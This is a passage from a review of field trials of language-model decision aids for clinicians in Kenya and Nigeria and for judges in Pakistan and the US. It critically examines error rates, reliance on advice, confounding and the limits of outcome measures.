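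A tool can show an alert only when it detects a possible error, as AI Consult's traffic-light alerts in Kenya are designed to do. This would reach an overconfident GP, provided that her notes contain the warning sign. If she never asked whether a patient's pain had spread to the arm, she may take the lack of an alert as confirmation of her judgment.

In court, the effect of error alerts depends heavily on what counts as an error. An alert that a sentence exceeds the legal maximum, or that a time limit on detention has passed, is easy to verify and rarely controversial. A judge who is alerted that most judges would have jailed the defendant learns only that she is in a minority. If such an alert appears every time she departs from the usual result, it adds to the pressure to conform.

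## Field trials in primary care

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers see most of the patients. It has added a language model tool called AI Consult to its patient record system, and four studies have examined the tool's use. Unlike vignette studies, these can test whether real patients do better when the person treating them has a model's advice.

### A check that runs in the background

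The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave the model's feedback only when a clinician clicked a button in the record and chose the type they wanted. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Staff told them that clinicians tended to skip the tool when a case looked familiar. A clinician who is confidently wrong is therefore unlikely to ask for feedback. Obong'o and colleagues recommend looking for designs that don't wait for a request.

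Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians used this first version. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits. Hallucinations appeared in 3.4%. For example, the model misread "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of these at least some of it appeared in the clinician's final notes. In 118 visits, the tool helped to reduce or remove a risk in the original notes. But clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits.

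Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians took up harmful advice more readily than helpful advice. The comparison may be unfair to the clinicians. In 37 of the 115 visits, the model's error was omitting an important possible diagnosis. A clinician who had missed the same diagnosis could seem to have followed the advice just by leaving her notes unchanged. The same problem appeared in the Spanish simulation, where doctors made many of the assistant's mistakes without seeing its suggestions.

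The second version, from January 2025, runs without a request:

1. The clinician fills in the record as usual. The software starts a check whenever she leaves one of five fields: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines.
2. It sends everything entered so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt includes a summary of the relevant guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics and examples of minor and serious problems.
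3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before she can continue.
5. She then changes her entry or leaves it as it is. If she changes it, the software checks it again.

A missing temperature or pulse can trigger a red alert, and so can an unnecessary antibiotic. Penda adjusted the thresholds after clinicians complained of too many alerts. It chose GPT-4o partly for speed, because clinicians find it awkward to act on advice that arrives after they have explained the plan to the patient.

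### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the second version in 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic, and the analysis included 57 clinicians with it and 49 without it. For the clinicians without it, the software ran the same checks but hid the results, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen.

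A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table gives the results from March onwards, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool.

| Part of the visit | Relative fall in errors | 95% confidence interval | Visits for each error avoided |
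|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

The numbers in the last column are low because the raters found so many errors. The table's figures imply that they found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% and 49%. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from a diagnostic-safety group in San Francisco, warns that the unusually high error rates without the tool, and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic error, may have inflated the gains.

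The raters also disagreed a lot. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is less serious than it sounds, because when raters don't know which group they are marking, their disagreement usually makes a real difference between the groups harder to detect rather than creating a false one.

It would be a bigger problem if better notes only looked like better care, since the raters saw nothing else.

 

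AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asked about a cough but didn't write down the answer could lose marks, whereas an alert would have reminded her to record it. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore come from better record-keeping, but probably not all of it, because the raters also found fewer wrong prescriptions.

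Giving clinicians the tool was not enough to make them use it. In the first month, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the group that could not see the alerts. Penda then began what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues coached clinicians at each clinic, managers tracked how many visits each clinician left "in red", and clinicians learned how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% afterwards.

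Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also fixed slow responses and adjusted the alerts during the first month. Clinicians can also improve their ranking by giving in to mistaken red alerts, which resembles the pressure to conform that Satterthwaite described in Chinese courts.

The colours did track diagnostic errors, which raters found in 46% of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. But raters also found treatment errors in 34% of visits with a green tick for treatment, so a clinician who reads the tick as approval will often be wrong by the raters' standard.

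Over 11 weeks, clinicians with the tool also seemed to learn from it rather than become deskilled. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, with no similar fall in the other group. Nobody tested them with the tool switched off, so it is unclear whether they became better clinicians or just better at writing what the software looks for.

The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. Only about four in ten patients answered. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of their care, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%).

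Penda's safety reports include one death in each group. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which the software, running in the background, produced several red alerts that the clinician could not see. In the group with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software recommended giving oxygen. The infant's death came early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

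OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and writing. Seven of the 18 authors worked there, and ten worked at Penda. Hiding the groups from the raters guards against favouritism in the scores, but not in the choice of what to measure or emphasise.

### Treatment failure within 14 days

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial of the second version at all 16 clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Two family physicians, who did not know which group a patient was in, then judged whether each reported problem was a treatment failure. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms,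 needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means that failure was less likely with the tool, but this interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

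The raw percentages slightly favour the clinicians without the tool, while the adjusted figure favours those with it, probably because the two groups' patients were split differently between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

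The table shows how this could happen, using real patient numbers and invented failure rates. In this example, the tool prevents a quarter of failures at each clinic.

| Clinic | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 3% of 1,088 patients, about 33 failures | 4% of 401 patients, about 16 failures |
| Pipeline | 0.75% of 90 patients, about 1 failure | 1% of 585 patients, about 6 failures |
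| Both clinics together | 2.8% | 2.2% |

The tool looks harmful in the bottom row, although it helps at each clinic. The adjusted analysis reduces this distortion by accounting for differences between clinics and between clinicians. The article lists patients by clinic but not failures by clinic, so it is only an inference that differences between clinics reversed the result in the real trial. Differences between clinicians, some of whom saw many more patients than others, could also have contributed.

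The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians are free to ignore. Their estimate amounts to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. By a standard sample-size formula, and with the trial's other assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would require more than 30,000 patients. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000.

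The notes improved when clinicians had the tool: Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with it. But clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the reviewers may partly have been grading the model's own text. Specific actions changed much less. Clinicians gave antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, and they newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed with the tool and 5.5% of those assessed without it. Both differences could be due to chance.

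Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. The researchers did this analysis after the trial, and the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the tool. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. The median consultation took 11 minutes in each, so this trial found little of the extra time seen in the earlier study.

Clinicians' notes can improve without patients' outcomes changing. Raters in the earlier study found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet around 96% of the patients reached by phone felt better within eight days. Most coughs and fevers clear up even when the prescription is imperfect. Other mistakes, such as missing high blood pressure, cause harm too late for a 14-day trial to detect. The better notes may therefore have prevented harm that nobody measured, or made little difference to anyone's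 health.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts the ratings in its headline, although the trial's main outcome was treatment failure. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in it that the trial shows AI can be "integrated safely" into clinical work. The article itself is more careful and includes a warning that the trial could not detect rare harms. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice to develop the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

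### One thousand red alerts

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts, and how clinicians responded. The panel judged 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the advice, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%.

| Panel's view of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed | Total |
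|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |

The panel judged 716 of the clinicians' decisions about the advice (71.6%) to be unjustified. In 701 of these, the clinician had followed the advice only partly or not at all, and in the other 15 she had followed it fully. The panel therefore found far more under-reliance than over-reliance, even though the software had forced each clinician to acknowledge the alert.

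Clinicians distinguished somewhat between good and unsafe advice. They rejected 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the good advice, though the first figure is rough because there were only 42 unsafe cases. They fully followed about a fifth of each kind.

The panel, which judged from the records without meeting the patients, may have overstated the under-reliance. Most of the decisions it objected to (487) involved advice that the clinician had partly followed. If an alert recommended a test and a change of medicine, for example, the clinician might change only the medicine because a patient paying in cash refused the test. Advice can also be "safe and appropriate" even when the clinician's own plan is not wrong, and rejecting it is then not under-reliance in the strict sense.

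Still, good advice outnumbered unsafe advice by 918 pieces to 42. If the panel was broadly right, these clinicians would have done better to follow red alerts more often. That conclusion depends on how well a doctor can judge advice from the notes, which a study in Nigeria tested.

### When the checker has seen the patient

The working paper *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 660 patient visits at two clinics in Kano. Community health extension workers, who hold a three-year diploma and normally do basic and preventive care, examined each patient and wrote a plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. An on-site physician then examined the same patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and later rated both versions of the worker's plan without being told which was which.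 Patients with relevant symptoms were also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

In response to the feedback, the workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. They said it had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

The physicians who had seen the patients found little improvement. They thought that 64% of the original plans contained an error. After the feedback, the share was about one percentage point lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell from 38% to 36%, but tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

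The effects on laboratory testing were also mixed. The feedback led workers to order fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, which saved money in the dry season, when malaria is rare. But it also led them to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, and one of each was positive. Treatment for the three conditions did not match the test results significantly better than before. In one case, the model's advice was to start treatment only after a positive malaria test. The worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug, and the patient turned out to have malaria.

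Academic physicians who read only the notes saw a larger improvement than the on-site physicians did. They reviewed 59 cases, which the researchers chose because the original plan seemed harmful or the ratings had changed a lot. The academics found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the error rate was 16 percentage points lower after the feedback. The on-site physicians saw a fall of only about 4 points in the same cases, which could be chance. Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with high blood pressure. The academics gave more credit for treating it, perhaps because they understood the long-term risks better. The on-site physicians may instead have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. The study can't show which group was right.

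The disagreement is a reason to trust the size of the Kenyan gains less, because both the fall in errors and the verdict on the red alerts are based on doctors' readings of notes. It doesn't show that those doctors were wrong.

Abaluck and colleagues also used GPT-5 to classify the advice, which contained about 3.8 suggestions per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. Based on the published averages, workers followed about 37% of the suggestions that brought their plans closer and 34% of those that moved them further away. In terms of the earlier calculation, *g* and *b* were nearly equal, so the workers hardly filtered the advice. A physician's plan is an imperfect standard, but the physicians found as many malaria, urine and anaemia cases as the workers while using far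 fewer tests.

Poor notes explain only part of this. The researchers reran the model with the physician's description of the patient instead of the worker's. Its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the physician's plan.

The Nigerian workers knew that their plans would not affect anyone's care, and most of the patients would normally have gone on to a physician. If the workers had been responsible for the patients' care, they might have checked the advice more carefully.

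### GPs in richer countries

The American and Spanish trials described earlier did not involve real patients. Some clinical trials elsewhere have tested other kinds of tool. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a mainly Chinese team's randomised trial of a chatbot. Agweyu and colleagues also cite a small Japanese trial in which a model drafted notes for clinicians to check, and the notes improved. Unlike AI Consult, neither kind of tool checks a clinician's decisions as she makes them.

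The size of the Kenyan gains probably won't carry over. A GP has many more years of training than a clinical officer, so should make fewer errors for a tool to correct. Only 1.5% of patients in the Kenyan trial were over 55, and 60% had a fever or an infection, whereas a GP in England or Switzerland spends much of the day with older people who have several long-term illnesses and take many medicines. AI Consult might be more useful for such patients, because nobody can remember every interaction between their drugs, or it might produce so many alerts that the GP stops reading them. The African studies include too few of these patients to show which is more likely.

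Penda is also an unusual employer because it controls its own record system and could coach its clinicians and rank them by how they responded to alerts. Many GPs run their own practices and would resent being ranked. Without coaching and ranking, a GP surgery might get results closer to those of Penda's first month, when clinicians with the tool left nearly as many problems unresolved as those without it.

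Benefit is hard to measure in general practice because serious harm after a single appointment is rare. A trial that counted only deaths and hospital admissions would need an enormous number of patients. A smaller trial could follow people with diabetes or high blood pressure for a year and measure their blood sugar or blood pressure. To assess diagnosis, it could have a second doctor examine a sample of the patients, as in the Nigerian study. If diagnoses are judged only from the notes, a tool that improves the notes can look better than it is.

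## Field trials in courts

Before language models came into use, researchers tested decision aids called risk scores on real court cases. These scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or offend again, based on facts such as age and criminal record. A score often comes with a recommendation, so researchers can see whether the judge followed it.

### Risk scores for bail and sentencing

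At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond (a signed promise to return) or to require cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Imai and colleagues, describes an experiment with a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. The judge received the score and a recommendation in randomly selected cases and decided the others without them.

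Nobody can observe what would have happened after the other decision, but random selection solves part of this problem. It makes the people in the two sets of cases alike on average, so about as many in each set would offend if released on a signature bond. Suppose that when the judge has the score, she releases 10 fewer people per 1,000 cases who go on to offend. She must then have required cash bail from about 10 more people who would have offended if released on a signature bond.

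*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) finds that the recommendations did not improve decisions about cash bail. Using the score alone or a language model alone gave worse results than leaving the decision to the judge, so the advice to "follow whoever is more accurate" would favour the judge in this court.

Risk scores had more influence on sentencing in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024). Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but also systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing crime. The scores did not reduce imprisonment or detectably improve public safety. In a 2019 working paper on the same research, Stevenson and Doleac reported that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, but that judges appeared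 to use the scores less over time.

Not all of these departures were under-reliance. A judge might give a young man a lighter sentence because she thinks youth makes him less blameworthy, although young people reoffend more often. She may be right to depart from the recommendation even if the score is right about his risk. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research on risk scores and concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

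### A chatbot for Pakistan's trial courts

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial courts had about 1.86 million cases pending in 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report a randomised trial of JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built with Pakistan's judicial academy. The 1,559 judges who enrolled make up about half of the country's trial judges.

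JudgeGPT uses retrieval-augmented generation:

1. The judge types a question or pastes in a text, and the software turns it into search terms.
2. It searches 129,235 documents, which it has cut into passages of about 1,000 words or parts of words. The collection holds 943 statutes and 128,292 court rulings from 1900 to 2024.
3. It adds the ten best-matching passages to the prompt, along with hidden instructions to cite only the cases provided.
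4. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family writes the answer, with footnotes that open the retrieved passages.

The search ranks passages by the words they share with the search terms, not by meaning, so a search for "eviction" could miss a ruling that uses only "ejectment". Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges to verify the references, but the paper doesn't report how often judges opened the footnotes or how often the answers were wrong.

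The judges' access, training and starting dates differed:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training, first cohort | 487 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT | March 2024 |
| Targeted training, second cohort | 492 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT | September 2024 |
| Targeted training, third cohort | 218 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT | February 2025 |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | February 2025 |
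| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | February 2025 |

Focus groups with judges had suggested that access alone would not lead to effective use. Each course had six lectures. In the targeted course, judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT and learned to check for fabricated citations. The general course covered subjects such as search tools and bias in AI, but not how to use JudgeGPT.

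Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had sent an average of just over 200 prompts each, about four times as many as those with general training. Some of these prompts were for the targeted course's five assignments that required AI, but the gap kept widening after the course ended. Across the whole trial, the number of active users later fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, when 1,531 people had accounts.

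About 55% of judges in the control group said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week in their judicial work, presumably through public chatbots. The figure was about 13 percentage points higher among judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training. However, most of those judges had signed up in an earlier round than the control group and may have been keener on AI from the start. When Mehmood and colleagues counted only the third cohort, which signed up in the same round as the control group, the difference was 8 points and could be due to chance. It was 7 points for judges with general training.

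### What judges asked for

The researchers had a language model classify the judges' chats by the kind of help they wanted. The table gives the average share of each kind across 805 judges.

| Request | Share of a judge's conversations |
|---|---|
| Answer a general legal question | 40% |
| Improve a text the judge had written | 17% |
| Write a new text, such as an order | 15% |
| Find statutes or rulings | 12% |
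| Suggest what to decide in a particular case | 8% |
| Summarise a document or answer questions about it | 4% |
| Criticise an argument or a draft | 1% |
| Translation, personal use and other | 3% |

The researchers also classified what judges wanted from each conversation. In 18% of a typical judge's conversations, the judge delegated substance, meaning they supplied the facts and left the decision, the reasons or the writing of the ruling largely to the model. For example, one judge described a dispute between two brothers over a business that may have belonged to their late father, and asked how the case should end. In another 17% of conversations, the judge had already settled the substance and wanted JudgeGPT only to write or edit the text.

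Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker, which is a fair description of most conversations. But users had held about 135,000 conversations by May 2026, and if they delegated substance in 18% of them, they did so roughly 24,000 times. Some of these were probably course exercises, and in others the judge may have rejected the answer. The model that classified the conversations processed only what judges typed, not JudgeGPT's replies, so the classification can't show what judges did with the advice.

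Targeted training led judges to use language models more for improving and summarising texts and less for general legal questions, which the course had described as especially prone to hallucination. It also led to more requests in which the judge had already made the decision. Few judges in any group asked for criticism of a draft, although this leaves the decision with the judge.

### More cases resolved

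The headline result is that courts resolved more cases where more judges had JudgeGPT and targeted training. Pakistan publishes case counts by district, not by judge, so the researchers had to work with whole districts. For each of 118 districts, they calculated the share of sitting judges who had joined the first cohort in March 2024. They then tested whether districts with a larger share had a bigger increase in resolved cases in 2024, compared with earlier years. Their estimate was:

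extra cases resolved in a year = 9,239 × share of judges in the first cohort

In the median district the share was about 20%, which gives 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,200.

This result shows only the combined effect of JudgeGPT and targeted training. The general-training and control groups started in February 2025, after the case counts ended, so it is unknown whether access without targeted training would also have raised the number of resolved cases. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that most of the gains disappear without training. That is roughly true of how much judges used the tool, but the trial did not test whether it is true of resolved cases.

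A more basic problem is that early access to JudgeGPT was randomized among the judges who enrolled, but the number who enrolled in each district was not random. For example, two districts might have 20 judges each, with ten enrolling in one and two in the other. If half of those who enrol get early access, the shares of all judges with early access are 25% and 5%, and the whole difference comes from enrolment. A district where many judges volunteer for an evening course may have an energetic chief judge who is also speeding up cases in other ways.

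Mehmood and colleagues offer several answers to this objection. Their method removes lasting differences between districts because it compares each district with its own past. The share of judges with early access was not significantly related to a district's earlier caseload, number of judges or appeals. Districts with larger shares did not follow a clearly different trend before 2024. They also reshuffled the treatment 1,000 times, and the real estimate for resolved cases was far from most of the shuffled estimates.

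These checks make it less likely that the result is a fluke or reflects a long-standing difference between districts. They can't rule out a new development in 2024 in the districts where many judges enrolled. A better check would compare districts that had the same enrolment but, by chance, different numbers of early places. The published calculations do not adjust for enrolment. High-enrolment districts would also tend to have more judges in the second cohort, who got JudgeGPT in September 2024, so part of the estimated effect may come from those judges.

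The year 2024 was also unusual because Pakistan's district courts resolved about 5.0 million cases, up from 3.3 million in 2023, and criminal cases rose from 1.8 million to 3.2 million. The researchers' method allows for a national increase but assumes that it adds the same number of cases to every district. A large district would normally gain more than a small one. If large districts also had larger shares of early users, the estimated effect of JudgeGPT would include some of the national increase. The researchers adjusted for the number of judges and vacancies in each district, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

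### How large is the effect?

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The paper's summary statistics list a maximum of 48 for the share of judges with early access, although a share cannot be more than 1. This may be a mistake in the table. But if that value was used in the main calculation, one district could have had a very large influence on the result, because the formula would add about 443,000 cases for that district. The estimate stayed positive, however, whichever region the researchers left out.

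An alternative calculation used the number of early users instead of their share. It also linked JudgeGPT to more resolved cases, but the estimate was less certain and very different in size. Doubling the number of early users was associated with about 15,000 more resolved cases in a district, compared with 1,848 in the main calculation when the share doubled from 20% to 40%.

Even the smaller effect looks large relative to how much the judges used JudgeGPT. The researchers estimate that it amounts to 38.5 extra resolved cases a month for each judge with access, on top of a normal 115. Over 40 weeks, that would be about 350 extra cases per judge. Each judge sent just over 200 prompts in that time, including the homework, so each prompt would have had to lead to more than one extra resolved case on average. This is possible if a judge asks for a standard order once and reuses it in dozens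 of simple cases. Otherwise, the estimate is probably too high or includes the effect of something else.

The paper's figure of $38.50 saved for every dollar spent depends on this estimate. If each judge resolves a third more cases, eight judges can do the work of ten, and the courts save two salaries. The costs include computing but not the labour of building and maintaining the tool. Mehmood and colleagues say that they did not observe any reduction in judges or budgets. Pakistan's backlog is so long that a court would more likely keep all ten judges and clear more cases.

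Better models than GPT-4 might well save judges more time, but the trial may have overstated the gain from GPT-4 itself. Its estimate of the productivity gains is therefore not necessarily a minimum, although The Decoder suggests it is because newer models are better.

### What resolved cases and appeals can measure

A court can increase its count of resolved cases without becoming any better at deciding them. A claim dismissed because the claimant did not turn up counts as much as a murder trial with 20 witnesses. Judges can also raise the count by taking easy cases first and leaving difficult ones waiting. Staffing studies like those in Wisconsin and New Orleans partly solve this problem by weighting each type of case by the minutes it usually takes. Weighting Pakistan's cases in the same way would show whether the extra cases represented much extra work, but not whether the judges had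 decided them correctly.

If judges were resolving more cases by rushing, more of the losing parties might appeal, so the researchers looked at appeal rates. Districts averaged about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. At the median level of exposure to JudgeGPT, the estimated rate was less than 1% lower, a difference that was not statistically significant under the stricter tests.

The lack of an increase in appeals is mildly reassuring, because if JudgeGPT had led judges to make many obviously bad rulings, some of the losing parties would probably have appealed. But the figures cover only appeals to other judges within the district courts. The researchers could not yet study High Court appeals or count how many rulings a higher court overturned, because those cases can take years.

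Even complete appeal figures would be a weak measure of whether decisions are correct. Whether someone appeals depends on money, time and advice as well as on the ruling. A tenant who wrongly loses her home may be unable to afford a lawyer, while a rich landlord may appeal against a correct decision to gain time. A chatbot could also reduce appeals just by making rulings more confident and better organised, if this persuades losing parties that an appeal is hopeless even when the ruling is wrong.

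The share of appeals that succeed would be more informative, because a second court has examined those cases. It would still leave out most mistakes about which witness to believe.

### The quality of the judgments

The judges also submitted about 4,000 of their own rulings, written before and after the courses. JudgeGPT with targeted training raised the share of text that a detector classified as AI-written by an estimated 8.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 15% in the control group. The researchers found no clear change in length or readability. They estimated that each ruling contained 2.9 fewer references to statutes and precedents, compared with an average of 7.4 in the control group, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish a large fall from no change.

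To measure quality, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini compare earlier and later judgments by the same judge. It rated the later one better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for the control group. The difference could be due to chance. The control group's result is also odd, because the figure should be about 50% for judges whose writing had not changed. Nearly half of the apparent benefit therefore comes from a decline in the control group with no obvious cause. Judges may have submitted different kinds of case the second time.

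Two Pakistani lawyers checked the method by comparing 90 pairs of judgments without knowing which came first. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The model was therefore about as good a judge of writing as a second lawyer. But the lawyers and the model read only the judgments, so they could tell whether the reasons were clear and well organised, but not whether the judge had believed the right witness. The doctors who rated clinical notes in Kenya had the same difficulty.

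For judges who had JudgeGPT but only general training, the estimated change in the quality of judgments was positive but very uncertain. The published results do not support the warning in the paper's ethics appendix that access without targeted training may reduce quality, but they are too imprecise to rule out a reduction.

GPT-5-mini also scored the judgments from 0 to 3 for language biased against women and for unnecessary appeals to Islamic authority. JudgeGPT made no statistically significant difference to either score. The control group's average score for gender bias was 0.26, and the margin of error was too wide to rule out an increase of more than 50%. A judge can also treat women unfairly without using biased language, for example by setting a higher standard for their evidence.

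### Wrong advice and the people in court

The trial is by far the largest experiment on judges and language models, but it did not measure how often JudgeGPT gave wrong advice or how often judges followed it, so it provides no estimate of over-reliance or under-reliance. The Kenyan researchers, by contrast, could compare each red alert with what the clinician did next. JudgeGPT's most common task was answering general legal questions, and a wrong answer may affect a ruling without leaving any trace in it.

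Lawyers could take a random sample of conversations about real cases from the platform's records, check JudgeGPT's answers against the law, and see whether any errors reappear in the judge's final ruling. This would roughly estimate the share of bad advice that judges follow. To identify over-reliance, the researchers could also have some judges record a provisional view before opening the chatbot.

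The trial also collected nothing from litigants. People who have waited years for a decision benefit when their case is resolved, but the district figures don't show how long anyone waited, which side won, whether the parties knew that the judge had consulted a chatbot, or whether they had a chance to answer any new point it raised. Researchers could interview litigants whose judges did and did not have JudgeGPT, and ask whether they felt the judge had listened to them. They could also compare how often tenants, women and people without lawyers won before the two groups of judges. A difference would show that access to the tool had changed who wins, though it would not prove that either group was deciding wrongly.

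## Surveys of use and reports of failure

Mehmood and colleagues could count Pakistani judges' prompts because they ran JudgeGPT themselves. Most judges and GPs who use a language model do so through a public chatbot or a commercial research service, and outsiders can't see what they ask. Estimates of how many judges and GPs use these models therefore rely on surveys.

### What US federal judges report

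For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues drew a random sample of 502 judges from the 1,738 then active in four kinds of US federal court. They emailed each a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 (22.3%) answered. Linna says in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that he knows of no earlier survey on AI that used a random sample of federal judges.

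Of those who answered, 61.6% had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 5.4% used one daily and another 17% weekly.

The share of users also depends on the question. In answer to the first question, 62% of the judges reported using at least one of the tools. When the researchers then asked what judges used AI for, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", which leaves 49% as users. Fifteen of the judges who ticked this answer had just reported using one of the tools, three of them weekly. Some may have forgotten, or may not think of a feature inside a legal database as AI.

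Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which accounts for random sampling error but not for the 390 judges who did not reply. Sixty-nine judges reported using AI. If none of the judges who did not reply had used it, the share in the sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey can't show where between them the true figure lies. Judges who like AI may have been more likely to reply. Others may have preferred not to discuss it, since two federal judges had admitted to AI-related errors only weeks before.

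| Type of judge | Answered | Use AI at least weekly | Never use it | Formally forbid staff to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 31 of 92 | 32% | 35% | 7% |
| Magistrate | 32 of 177 | 22% | 38% | 27% |
| District | 43 of 182 | 14% | 47% | 26% |

Only six appeal judges answered, too few to support conclusions about appeal courts. The other groups are also small, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

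Legal research was the most common use of AI, reported by 30% of judges, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Two judges said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders, and three said they used it to edit such documents. Five used it to "inform decisions" and two to "make decisions", though the question didn't make clear what either phrase meant in practice.

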